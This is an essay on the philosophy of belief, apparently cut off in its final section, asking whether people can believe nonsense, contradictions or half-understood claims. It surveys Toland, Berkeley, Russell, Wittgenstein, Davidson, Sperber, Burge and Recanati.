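# Can a mind believe what it cannot make coherent? Belief, meaning and the limits of attributing beliefs

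## What does it mean to believe something?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "belief" to mean the attitude a person takes to anything she regards as true. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of believing that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People go on believing such things while they think about something else. In everyday English, speakers often use "I believe that..." to signal a faith-like conviction or, confusingly, to signal that they are unsure, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini note in *Belief* (2025), but the philosophical sense implies neither.

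People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. This explanation works because it is easy to say what Sydney believes. It is harder to say what people believe when they profess things that contradict each other, that they cannot explain when asked, or that on some accounts mean nothing at all. Whether such people believe what they say, and what an observer would have to know before attributing a belief to them, an animal or a machine, depends a good deal on what one takes a belief to be.

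### What is believed

Most philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that relates a thinker to a proposition. A proposition is what a meaningful declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one person may believe that it will rain, while another doubts it and a third hopes for it.

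The content of a thought or a sentence is what it represents as being so. The content of Sydney's belief, for example, is that there is beer in the fridge. Truth conditions are the circumstances in which a content would be true. Someone who understands "There is milk in the fridge" knows what would make it true before she has looked. Concepts are the components thinkers combine to form contents. Nobody can think that salmon are fish without some concept of a salmon and some concept of a fish, though philosophers disagree about how much a person must know about fish to have the concept.

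A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that p", such as "Ahmed believes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". The reporter chooses the words that follow "that", which can make a report ambiguous. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a man called Ralph who sees someone suspicious in a trenchcoat and concludes that he is a spy. Ralph doesn't know that the man is the mayor. Whether Ralph believes that the mayor is a spy depends on how we read the report. On the de dicto reading, which captures how Ralph himself thinks of the matter, he does not, and he would say so. On the de re reading, which only picks out the man his belief is about, he does. A charge of incoherence has to use the de dicto reading. Otherwise, if Ralph also believes that the mayor is not a spy, a reporter using her own descriptions could say that he believes of one man both that he is a spy and that he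 is not, although Ralph has made no mistake in logic.

### Three theories and a carton of milk

Suppose that Tom is sitting on his sofa, and the question is whether he believes there is milk in the fridge.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right role. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's famous version, the representation is a sentence in an internal "language of thought"; others think it is more like a map. Tom believes there is milk in the fridge if his mind contains a representation with that content, ready for use when he works out what he needs from the shop or how to get a white coffee. The role matters because Tom could also represent milk in the fridge while daydreaming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture. However, it has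 trouble explaining beliefs that nobody has ever formulated. A person who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and she can hardly have stored a representation for each. The usual reply is that she believes these things implicitly, because she could quickly derive them from something she has stored.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of that belief, whatever the inner machinery. Eric Schwitzgebel, who has long defended the view, includes feelings as well as behaviour among the relevant dispositions in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), and *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* adds cognitive ones. So Tom believes there is milk in the fridge if he would go there when he wanted milk, would say yes if someone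 asked, would feel surprised by an empty shelf and would readily conclude that he can have cereal. Critics of older, purely behavioural versions pointed out that people with the same belief may behave quite differently. If Tom dislikes milk, he will never go and get it. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had strong reasons to keep quiet. Largely because of such cases, recent dispositionalists count private reactions, such as silent disapproval, and consider a person's other beliefs and desires when describing how a belief typically shows itself.

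Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. When Tom pours some cereal, walks to the fridge and opens the door, the simplest explanation is that he wants milk and believes it is in there. If that explanation keeps working, interpretationists say, he has the belief, and nothing more about him needs to be discovered. The two best-known interpretationists are Donald Davidson, who started from the problem of interpreting a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language, and Daniel Dennett, who calls the strategy of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Both accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a person equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which one describes her real beliefs. Dennett also accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would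 have beliefs.

The three accounts agree about an ordinary Tom, but they differ about Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and his actual and potential behaviour is that of a normal human being. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can say at once that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A strict representationalist first needs to know what is inside him. The accounts also differ if Tom says "There's milk in the fridge" whenever anyone asks, yet drives out to buy more every evening, complaining that he has none. A representationalist can suppose that Tom has stored the right content but keeps failing to retrieve it at the right moment. A dispositionalist will say that Tom matches the profile of a milk-believer in some respects and not in others,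 and may see no further question about what he really believes. People who profess a creed but hardly act on it are in something like Tom's position.

All three definitions take for granted that "p" stands for something. They explain what it is to believe that p in terms of a representation with the content p, the dispositions typical of someone who believes that p, or an attribution of the belief that p.

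### Four ways for a content to go wrong

Someone who believes the plain falsehood "Paris is in Spain" is wrong about geography, but it is clear what she believes. The sentence has truth conditions, and the world does not meet them. We can also recognise a false belief as a belief without knowing that it is false. In *Knowledge and Belief*, Williamson imagines that Mary believes there is life on other planets and John believes there is none. One of them must be wrong, and although nobody can yet say which, both clearly have beliefs.

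Belief in a contradiction is harder to explain. "The door is locked and the door is not locked" is grammatical and uses only familiar words, but no possible state of the door would make it true. What someone who believed it would be believing depends partly on what propositions are. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which it is true. Every contradiction is then the same empty set, so believing the one about the door would be the same as believing that Paris both is and is not in Spain. Philosophers who think that propositions have parts, arranged much like the words of a sentence, can distinguish these two beliefs. They still have to explain what it would be like to act on the belief that the door is locked and not locked. Two separate beliefs that contradict each other are easier to understand, because each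 has its own conditions under which it would be true.

A person may also grasp a statement only in part. The standard example, which Robert Stalnaker developed from one of Dennett's, is a small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor". At first she is more or less repeating a noise, and over the years she gradually comes to understand it as any adult does. Stalnaker suggests that at some point in between it is best to say that she "sort of" believes it, and he explains the phrase by the possibilities she can exclude. She might know, say, that Daddy does not drive a bus for a living but be quite unable to tell a doctor from a nurse. The defect is in the child's understanding, not in the sentence. Adults are often no better placed. Someone who knows no chemistry can apparently believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. The anthropologist Dan Sperber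 has emphasized cases in which adults understand even less of what they believe.

The last example is a string with no content, "Blahbedy red", which Cappelen's *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought* (2013) contrasts with "Nora is two years old". Philosophy Now's *Do Philosophers Talk Nonsense* warns against reading philosophers' accusations of nonsense in the ordinary sense, in which a claim is nonsense when it is obviously false. Cappelen makes the difference exact by defining a sentence, or an utterance of one, as nonsense if it has or expresses no content. "Blahbedy red" is therefore not false. Putting "It is not the case that" in front of it does not produce a truth, and two people who shouted it and its negation at each other would not be disagreeing.

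Nobody is tempted to believe "Blahbedy red". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that much of metaphysics was equally meaningless, including sentences about "the Absolute" and "the being of being", but that its writers and readers had failed to notice. *Saying Nothing and Thinking Nothing* likewise distinguishes pure gibberish from nonsense that seems to make sense. It defends the claim that such nonsense sometimes comes with an illusion of thought, a mental event that seems to the person having it to have content but has none. If that can happen, a speaker may be sincere and fluent without believing anything in particular.

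### Two intuitions that conflict

People defend, act on and die for creeds they cannot explain. Many Christians who profess that God is a Trinity could not say what it is for one God to be three persons. It seems perverse to tell them that they do not believe it, because we explain people's conduct by their beliefs, and theirs needs explaining. Gabriel Segal makes a related point about people who believed in ghosts or the ether, where the words refer to nothing. He argues, in a passage that Cappelen quotes, that observers can "make psychological sense of a very wide variety of human activity and cognition" only by crediting these people with the concepts. Carnap himself recognised the difficulty. He expected his attack on metaphysics to leave even sympathetic readers with a "painful feeling of strangeness", because so many able people had given their energy to what he said was nothing at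 all.

On the other side, if a statement has no content, nobody seems able to say what a person who believes it believes. To believe is to believe that something is the case, and *A Simple Argument for Faith Requiring Reasons* applies this premise to religious faith as well. In an exchange on the website AskPhilosophers, Maitzen and Rapaport (2012) considered whether anyone can believe a proposition without understanding it. Stephen Maitzen's test was whether you would sincerely assert "So-and-so believes that p but doesn't understand it". He would not, and he thinks the description is "conceptually confused". William Rapaport pointed to an old dispute in psychology that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had revived. On the view Gilbert takes from Descartes, people first understand a proposition and then accept or reject it. On the view he takes from Spinoza, which he favours, accepting a proposition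 is part of understanding it, and rejection comes afterwards if at all. Neither view, as Gilbert presents them, allows belief to come before understanding, so the dispute gives little support to the idea of belief without understanding.

Neither consideration settles much by itself. Segal's argument makes it likely that something in the believer's mind explains what she does, but that need not be a belief with exactly the content of the words she recites. Maitzen allows that his test may show only that such sentences are odd to assert, not that they are false. The test also treats understanding as all or nothing, yet it sounds ordinary to say of a schoolchild, "She believes that boron is an element, but she doesn't really understand what that means."

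### Believing that p and believing a sentence to be true

Part of the conflict may come from confusing two kinds of report. "S believes that p" reports a belief about whatever p concerns, such as milk or God. "S believes that the sentence 'p' is true" reports a belief about some words. Either can be true without the other. A German who knows no English can believe that snow is white and have no opinion about the English sentence "Snow is white". Now suppose a trusted friend tells Tom, who knows no German, that the sentence "Im Kühlschrank ist Milch" is true. Tom now believes that the sentence is true, but he won't go to the fridge for milk, because he has no idea that the sentence means there is milk in it. Representationalists, dispositionalists and interpretationists can all agree that he has not thereby come to believe anything about milk.

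Stalnaker applied the distinction to mathematics. He takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds, and on standard assumptions every mathematical truth is true in all of them. It seems to follow that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that the cosine of 0 is 1, which is absurd. Stalnaker avoids this by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences. A person can believe that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without believing the same of "the cosine of 0 is 1", and these two beliefs differ in content, if only because the words might have meant something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have followed him.

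The move looks more promising for defective contents. If a revered teacher announces that "Blahbedy red" expresses a deep truth, a pupil can believe that it does. Her belief is meaningful but false. It may lead her to repeat the words, teach them to others and quarrel with people who laugh at them. An observer can explain all of this without supposing that she believes that blahbedy red. Cappelen similarly proposes that a philosopher who writes down a sentence without content does so because he wrongly takes it to express a thought he wants to share.

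This account has problems when applied to real creeds. A Christian who recites the creed in Latin and one who recites it in Swahili would have beliefs about different strings of words, although both would say that they believe the same thing. Martyrs, too, generally think they are dying for how things stand with God, not for the truth of a formula. They could be wrong about their own state of mind, but anyone who says so needs a reason other than that it suits the theory. And the child whose father is a doctor fits neither report well for most of the time she is learning, because she knows too much for her belief to be only about the words but too little to have the same belief as her parents.

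## Does a belief need a meaningful proposition?

The case against believing nonsense fits into four steps.

1. A report of the form "S believes that p" is true only if S stands in a certain relation, the relation of believing, to the proposition that "p" expresses.
2. If "p" is nonsense, it expresses no proposition.
3. So if "p" is nonsense, there is nothing for S to stand in that relation to.
4. So if "p" is nonsense, no report of the form "S believes that p" is true.

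The second step is true by definition, given what philosophers in this debate mean by nonsense, so the argument depends mostly on the first. Ordinary speech supports that step. If Tom believes that there is milk in the fridge and his sister believes it too, there is something they both believe. If Tom believes everything his sister tells him, and she tells him that the milk has gone off, it follows that he believes the milk has gone off. These inferences are easy to explain if the words after "that" pick out a proposition, which one person can state and another can believe.

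The conclusion is only that the report is not true, because philosophers disagree about whether it is false or nonsensical. Cappelen describes a version of the argument, which he credits to Paul Boghossian, on which "I was thinking that p" is nonsense if "p" is, and a nonsensical report cannot be false. Cappelen himself allows that the report could be false, because it might presuppose that "p" expresses a proposition and be false if "p" does not. On either view, the pupil who reveres the words "Blahbedy red" does not have the belief that those words seem to describe.

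### Toland's Blictri and Berkeley's answer

An older form of the argument used ideas instead of propositions. In *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696), the freethinker John Toland argued that no genuine Christian doctrine lies beyond human understanding. His premise was that "the conceiv'd Ideas of things are the only Subjects of Believing", and of denying and approving as well. He used "idea" to mean whatever is immediately before the mind when it thinks. Words that bring no idea to mind therefore give a person nothing to believe. Toland's example was Blictri, a word that logicians had long used to illustrate meaningless sound. Suppose someone has an infallible assurance that a thing called Blictri exists, but has no notion what it is. Toland asked whether this person could fairly think himself any wiser than his neighbours.

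Toland applied the same rule to God. He argued that whoever reveals something must use intelligible words, and that a doctrine nobody can conceive will no more influence conduct than a prayer in an unknown language will excite devotion. But he did not require complete understanding. He said that he understood nothing better than the table he was writing on, although he could not count the parts into which it could be divided. So his argument, strictly taken, applies only to words with no idea behind them at all, and does not rule out belief in a holy mystery of which the believer has a dim or partial idea. Toland extended the argument to contradictions, because he thought that to call a ball white and black at once is "to say just nothing".

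Toland also confused two questions, what a person can believe and what she has good reason to believe. If the sincerest person on earth told him of a cane without two ends, he wrote, "I neither should nor could believe him." The "should" concerns evidence, and the "could" concerns whether there is anything to believe. In a 1697 reply, Peter Browne rejected Toland's view that evidence is the only ground of persuasion, but that dispute is about the "should". Even if a person may properly believe something on authority alone, what the authority tells her must still have a meaning.

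George Berkeley's *Alciphron* (1732) contains an argument that nobody can believe something expressed in meaningless words. The title character, a freethinker, makes it in the seventh dialogue. He says that words are signs of ideas, and that a speaker who has no ideas to go with his words is talking nonsense. He then looks for an idea of grace, the divine help that Christians say they receive, cannot find one, and concludes that faith in grace is impossible. Berkeley had once held the argument's main premise himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to George Berkeley*, his early notebooks contain the claim that all significant words stand for ideas.

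Berkeley's spokesman, Euphranor, asks Alciphron to apply the same test to "force". Once Alciphron sets aside the moving body, its motion and its visible effects, he has no idea for the word to stand for. Yet mechanics contains useful truths about forces, such as the rule that two forces acting together move a body along the diagonal of a parallelogram. Alciphron is unwilling to call mechanics nonsense, so he cannot dismiss grace merely because he lacks an idea of it. Berkeley concluded that language and faith often aim at "something of an active operative nature, tending to a conceived good". Talk of grace can direct a person's habits and hopes without putting a picture in her mind. According to Oxford University Press's blog, this conclusion covers all speech and belief. If so, Toland had found no special problem for religion.

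How much this damages the four-step argument depends on what Berkeley thought guiding conduct involves. *Religioosse keele käsitlus Berkeley "Alciphroni" VII dialoogis*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, sorts the interpretations into three groups and looks closely at those of David Berman and Kenneth Pearce. Berman reads Berkeley as an emotivist about the mysteries, meaning that sentences about them stir feelings and attitudes but state nothing. If Berman is right, the argument survives, because the attitude that shapes the lives of the faithful is not a belief that something is the case. Pearce reads the dialogue as offering a theory that words get their meaning from their use. On that reading, "grace" is meaningful, so the argument does not apply to it.

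Berkeley does not show on either reading that anyone can believe nonsense. He shows at most that Toland's test for nonsense was too strict. The example of force supports that conclusion well, but it is less help in defending belief in grace. Propositions about force support calculations that anyone can check by observing where a body goes, and a freethinker could reasonably ask what the equivalent is for grace. Guiding conduct is not enough by itself, because a shepherd's whistle guides a dog's conduct and nobody supposes that the dog believes the whistle.

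### Othello and the handkerchief

An argument like the four-step one would also rule out false belief. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. She does not, so her love for Cassio does not exist, and there can seem to be nothing for Othello to believe. Plato discussed a puzzle of this kind in the *Theaetetus*. The usual answer is that Othello stands in a relation to a proposition, which exists whether or not it is true. Bertrand Russell had once accepted this, but by 1910 he found it incredible that the world should contain false propositions in addition to facts, whether or not anyone thinks them.

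His alternative was the multiple-relation theory of judgment, which he presented in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with Othello as the example. Russell did without the proposition and let believing relate Othello directly to the things his belief is about, much as giving relates a giver, a gift and a recipient. When Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, one relation holds among four separate terms, which we can write as

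J(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

The four terms of Othello's belief (Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio) all exist, even though Desdemona does not love Cassio. Loving counts as an existing term because Russell held that a mind can be acquainted with relations. The belief is true if there is a fact in which loving joins Desdemona to Cassio, and false if there is not. Believing also has a direction, which is meant to distinguish Othello's belief from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona.

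The trouble comes from the place of loving in the scheme. In the fact that Desdemona loves Othello, loving joins two people. In Othello's false belief it cannot join Desdemona to Cassio, because then she would love him and the belief would be true. It has to appear as one more item on the list, on the same footing as Desdemona. Russell compared it to a brick in a structure for which believing is the cement. But if loving is only a brick, the theory gives no reason why another brick should not take its place. Suppose we put Desdemona's handkerchief there:

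J(Othello, Desdemona, the handkerchief, Cassio).

Each of these terms exists, Othello is acquainted with all of them, and nothing in the account prevents believing from joining them. Othello would then believe that Desdemona handkerchiefs Cassio. On this theory, his belief would even be false, since no fact joins the three terms in that way, although nobody can say what would have made it true.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student, raised this objection in 1913, using the example of a table that "penholders" a book. He repeated it in remark 5.5422 of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In C. K. Ogden's translation, a correct explanation of the form of "A judges p" must show that it is "impossible to judge a nonsense". He added that Russell's theory does not meet this condition.

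Russell could have added a rule that the third place must go to a relation, and the places on either side of it to things which that relation can join. In a manuscript of 1913 he tried something related by making the logical form of the judgment (roughly, "something has some relation to something") a further term. But the form is then just another term, and something still has to ensure that the others fit it. Wittgenstein also objected to needing any such supplement. In a letter to Russell that June he wrote that if A judges that a has the relation R to b, it must follow, without any further premise, that either a has R to b or it does not. On this view, whatever a person judges must already be something that is true or false. Russell abandoned the manuscript, and historians still disagree about why he found the objection so damaging. Stephen Sommerville and Nicholas Griffin argued that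 the extra rule would have made Russell's system circular, because he was relying on his account of judgment to explain which combinations make sense.

Wittgenstein treated the impossibility of judging nonsense as something any theory of judgment has to explain, but he did not argue for it. Someone who thinks people do believe nonsense can therefore reject this demand, and might even count it as a merit of Russell's theory that it allows such beliefs.

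It leaves less room than she might like, though. Every word in the handkerchief example stands for something, but "blictri" and "blahbedy" don't, so they supply no term for believing to join to the others. Russell's theory therefore rules out belief in them, just as the four-step argument does. Carnap likewise separated sentences that contain a meaningless word from sentences that combine meaningful words wrongly, such as "Caesar is a prime number". Philosophers dispute whether the second kind are nonsense. Ofra Magidor denies that they are, and Cappelen finds her view convincing. If she is right, somebody who believed that Caesar is a prime number would have a very strange belief, but its content would be an ordinary proposition.

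### Believing sentences instead

Another replacement for the first premise, sententialism, looks more likely to allow belief in nonsense. It holds that belief is a relation to sentences, or to particular utterances and inscriptions of them. The third step then no longer follows, because even if "Blahbedy red" expresses no proposition, the sentence exists and anyone can write it down. Michel Seymour's *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* lists Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine among those who have defended a version that uses quoted sentences, and Israel Scheffler and Donald Davidson among those who have preferred inscriptions.

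The simplest version fails because a believer need not know the English sentence that reports her belief. Carnap's analysis allows for this. As Seymour presents it, when Pierre, who speaks only French, believes that London is pretty, he believes a sentence of some language that means in that language what "London is pretty" means in English. But this makes the analysis depend on meaning again. For Pierre to believe that blahbedy red, he would have to accept a sentence that means what "Blahbedy red" means, and it means nothing. A sententialist could reply that all meaningless sentences trivially have the same meaning, namely none. Then anyone who accepted one piece of nonsense would believe every other piece as well, so a devotee of Blictri would also believe the pupil's nonsense.

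M. J. Cresswell objected to sententialism on the grounds that speakers do not believe meaningless expressions, so meanings are still an essential part of what people believe. By itself, this objection assumes what is in dispute here. But the example of Tom and the German sentence about milk gives it some independent support, since all that kept him from the fridge was not knowing what the sentence meant. Alonzo Church made a related point about belief reports. Suppose we tell a woman who knows no English, in French, that Pierre believes a sentence which means what "London is pretty" means in English. She learns nothing about Pierre's opinion of London, but she would learn exactly what it is if we told her "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie".

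Seymour answers both objections by building meaning into the sentences. On his theory, a belief report uses a sentence together with the semantic rules that give it meaning, rather than naming a string of marks and relating Pierre to it. If we put a meaningless string in the sentence's place, the whole report becomes meaningless. Seymour's theory therefore reaches the same result as Boghossian without using propositions.

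Seymour's account of belief supports the same conclusion. He distinguishes a "material" from an "intentional" sense of "believes". A dog barking at the foot of a tree materially believes "There is a cat in the tree" because its behaviour would get it what it wants only if that sentence were true. Nobody could materially believe "Blahbedy red", since nothing would count as its being true. On Seymour's definition, intentional belief requires both material belief and a disposition to assent to the sentence, so the pupil's disposition to assent is not enough. He does allow that people can believe a sentence without knowing what it means, provided that it has a meaning.

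One way of doing without propositions is the paratactic ("placed side by side") account in Davidson's paper "On Saying That" (1968). Davidson broke the report "Galileo said that the earth moves" into two sentences, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". The word "that" points to the second utterance, which the reporter makes herself. Her report is true if something Galileo uttered makes the two of them "samesayers", people who have said the same thing. This explains why a reporter may not freely exchange one description for another. If she uses different words, "that" points to a different utterance, and Galileo may not have said the same thing as that utterance.

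Davidson wrote mainly about saying, but we can treat belief in the same way and report of the pupil, "She believes that. Blahbedy red." As Cappelen notes, it is far from obvious that on Davidson's theory the words after "that" have to express a proposition. Here "that" points at a noise, so the first half of the report is meaningful, and the first premise of the four-step argument is false as it stands. But the report is not true, because its truth would require one of the pupil's beliefs to match the noise in content, and the noise has no content. Counting two people who utter the same gibberish as samesayers would not help, since a French reporter could then say what the pupil said only by making the same sounds, which would be quoting her. "She said 'Blahbedy red'" is true, but it does not follow that she said that anything is the case.

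One can also deny that "believes" expresses a relation. Logicians who do so treat "Pierre believes that" as an operator, a phrase that turns one sentence into a longer one, as "it is not the case that" does. This removes the first premise but does not show that anyone can believe nonsense, because the operator still needs a meaningful sentence to apply to.

### What the believer may still believe

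The argument therefore does not need its first premise in the original form, since each of the main alternatives keeps some requirement that rules out belief in Blictri. Its conclusion is only that if "p" is nonsense, nobody has a belief with the content that p, because there is no such content. A person who sincerely utters "p" may still believe something.

A speaker may have a meaningful thought but express it in meaningless words. Cappelen distinguishes three failures that Carnap took to occur together: a sentence may lack a meaning, a speaker may fail to say anything by uttering it, and she may fail to think anything. The first two can happen without the third. A patient who has lost the use of certain words after a stroke might say "Blahbedy red" when she means that the kettle is hot. An observer who inferred that she had no belief would be wrong, and could discover the mistake by watching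 what she did with the kettle.

She may also have a belief about the sentence. The logician Isaac Watts described a ploughman who hears from an honest and skilful mathematician that an ellipse is made by the section of a cone. The ploughman does not know what the terms mean, but he believes that the mathematician has some ideas under them and that those ideas are really connected. Watts thought we may justly call this believing the proposition, because the ploughman believes in more than a joining of sounds. That seems too generous. The ploughman's belief about the mathematician's ideas is true, but it gives him no opinion about ellipses in particular. He would be in the same position if the mathematician had told him something about logarithms.

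Watts made an exception for a ploughman who thought there were no ideas under the words, since they would then be mere sounds to him. Watts did not consider a mathematician who is himself confused and passes on a sentence that means nothing to anybody. The ploughman would trust him just as much, repeat the words just as faithfully, and falsely believe that they expressed ideas. Nothing in the ploughman's mind would have to differ between the two cases. An observer would have to question the mathematician to find out whether the ploughman had accepted a truth of geometry or nonsense.

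## Can people believe what they only half understand?

Watts's ploughman had no idea what an ellipse was, but most people who accept a statement on trust know most of the words in it and can draw a few conclusions from it. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, argued that such people do believe what they accept, though not in the same way that they believe someone is at the door when the bell rings. He compared the word "belief" to "jade", a name for two minerals that look much the same but have quite different chemical structures.

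### Two ways of holding a belief

Sperber argues that an animal can act on information only if it has a store of representations that it treats as facts without further checks. A mouse needs such a store to run away when it registers an approaching cat. Sperber calls the store a data-base and argues that people must have one too. Some of Mary's representations must count as beliefs because of where her mind keeps them. Attaching the label "I believe that" to a thought would not be enough, because she could merely imagine or doubt the labelled thought. She would have to believe the labelled thought too, and a second label would only raise the problem again. Sperber calls the beliefs in the store intuitive. Mary can use any of them as a premise, in combination with any of the others, without recalling how she came by it.

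People can also think about representations. Mary may have in her store the thought that Peter believes that the Earth is flat. That claim is then in her store too, in a sense, but only inside a thought about Peter, and she does not plan her journeys by it. Other surrounding thoughts support the claim inside them, such as "It has been proven that..." or "The teacher, who is to be trusted on such matters, said that..." Sperber calls these validating contexts, and writes V(R) for a claim R embedded in a validating context V. Someone who has V(R) in her store will assert R and agree when others assert it. She believes V(R) intuitively and, in Sperber's terms, believes R reflectively.

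Reflective beliefs need not be obscure. Most people who know what a prime factor is accept that those of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37 only because they have done the calculation or trust someone who has. Sperber thinks that scientists hold much of their science reflectively, relying on arguments where a pupil would rely on authority. A person can even hold the same belief both intuitively and reflectively. Sperber assumes that the sixth-century monk Cosmas, who had travelled widely, took it for granted on his journeys that the Earth was flat. Cosmas later defended this belief by citing Scripture and arguing that it was absurd to think people lived on the other side.

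### Disquotational incontinence

An obvious objection to this scheme starts from an ordinary case. You ask a railway employee about the last Sunday train to Oxford, and he tells you that it leaves at 11:45. At first you may think only that he said so, but surely you then believe that the train leaves at 11:45, and you can keep that belief even if you forget who told you. If people always do this, every reflective belief turns into an intuitive one as soon as they acquire it. Sperber calls the claim that they always do it "disquotational incontinence". He accepts that this may well happen with the train, but denies that it always happens.

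Sperber first argued that putting half-understood statements into the general store risks undetected contradictions. Suppose a boy stores "The Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one" there, next to what he knows about counting and families. He might infer that somebody can be his own father, and he could not tell whether he had discovered something, made a mistake or misunderstood the word "one". A person who does not know what follows from a statement cannot notice when it conflicts with her other beliefs, so a well-designed mind would keep the statement inside its validating context. Sperber still finds this argument reasonable but admits it is not compelling, because human minds may be badly designed in this respect.

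His newer argument relies only on the fact that everyone's stock of concepts is limited at any given time. Young Lisa hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until now she has understood "Sun" as the name of a single object, and she does not know what a sun in general would be. According to Sperber, she can form three intuitive beliefs:

- Her science teacher, whom she can rely on about such things, has told the class that "suns" exist in their millions.
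- There are millions of things like the Sun.
- There are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by "sun".

She cannot intuitively believe that there are millions of suns, because her store has no general concept of a sun. But she will now say that there are millions of suns, agree when others say so, and infer that there are many suns. She could not draw such an inference from a Latin formula she had learned by heart. So she believes the claim reflectively, and she cannot hold it apart from its validating context.

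Bob hears from his Sunday school teacher that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Unlike Lisa, he understands every word. But the words, in their usual senses, do not express a definite claim, which suggests that the teacher is using at least one of them in some other sense. Bob intuitively believes that his trustworthy teacher said this and that it must be true, whatever it means. He believes only reflectively that the three are one.

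Sperber counts both children as believers because they meet the ordinary standard. Bob will tell anyone who asks that he believes it. If people could believe only what they properly understood, many of the beliefs that anthropologists and historians study would no longer count as beliefs, and nobody could believe holy mysteries, which by definition lie beyond human understanding. Sperber thinks this stricter usage has drawbacks and no explanatory benefit. He says he would not much mind giving up the word "belief", since his claim is that people hold things true in two different ways. That claim is about how the mind stores what it accepts, and it leaves open whether Bob's state has the content that his words seem to give it.

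### Semi-propositional content

Sperber separately distinguishes two kinds of content, as he explained in a 2010 debate with the anthropologist Maurice Bloch, which appears in Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*. A belief has propositional content if the believer knows well enough, for ordinary purposes, what it presupposes and entails, as Joan does when she believes that coal burns. Its content is semi-propositional if the believer only half understands it, as when Bill believes that he has a guardian angel, or that a budget deficit is bad when he knows little economics. People can believe both kinds of content reflectively, but Sperber holds that nobody believes semi-propositional content intuitively. A semi-propositional belief is a poor premise because the believer does not know some of its more direct consequences, so she cannot reason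 far from it.

Some half-understood beliefs later become clear. A girl whose teacher tells her that there are negative numbers can hardly say what they might be, but she accepts that they exist and learns to write them with a minus sign. After enough exercises she takes them for granted. A child who is taught that God is everywhere also half understands what she believes, but no exercises will make it clear to her in the same way.

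When readers asked what "semi-propositional" meant, Sperber defined it more strictly in terms of possible worlds. A semi-propositional belief or statement has no truth value at most possible worlds, and nobody can say, even vaguely, which worlds those are. The statement that an object is blue may also be neither true nor false if the object's colour is on the border with green, but we can say which cases are doubtful, and in all the others the statement is plainly true or false. Sperber's standard example of a semi-propositional belief is the Trinity. He challenges his readers to describe, without circularity, the worlds in which the doctrine is unproblematically true.

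The two definitions do not cover the same beliefs. Bill's belief about deficits is semi-propositional by the original test because of what he does not know, but an economist might be able to say quite precisely what would make it true. Lisa's sentence about suns has a truth value at every possible world where astronomers could count suns, however little she knows. If a believer's ignorance does not affect what her words mean, it may not affect what she believes either.

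### Arthritis in the thigh

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people can have beliefs whose content depends on how others use a word. His example was a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and then comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he must be wrong. When his doctor explains this, the patient accepts the correction rather than replying that he was using "arthritis" in a sense of his own. Burge concluded that the patient had believed, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh.

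Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history and the same private thoughts about the word, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There his remark to the doctor could be true, and he would be expressing a different belief, because it would not be about arthritis. The difference in content comes entirely from how the people around him use the word.

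Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, gives an everyday case of the same kind. A man who confuses courgettes with cucumbers says that there are courgettes in the fridge, when there are only the cucumbers he put there. He has said something false, even though he had the cucumbers in mind. The case is good evidence about what he said but weaker evidence about what he believed, because a true belief about the cucumbers and a mistake about the word could explain everything he does at the fridge. Burge's patient is a better example, because he has no other concept readily available that would make his belief true.

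Disagreement gives another reason to separate what people believe from how well they understand it. The chemist John Dalton believed that atoms are indivisible, and a modern reader believes that they are not. Verdejo, in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, argues that the two contradict each other only if they share a concept of an atom, even though Dalton thought about atoms quite differently. If every difference in understanding produced a different thought, they would not be disagreeing. Dalton's case also shows that people who misunderstand a concept do not always rely on others who are better informed, since he was one of the founders of the modern concept.

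### Recanati's operator

In a 1997 reply to Sperber, François Recanati accepted that the half-believer has a validating belief, namely that a certain statement is true. But he denied that the statement is semantically indeterminate, or that accepting it is a special attitude distinct from plain belief. In his view, Lisa believes exactly what her teacher believes, in the ordinary sense, but she accesses the content differently.

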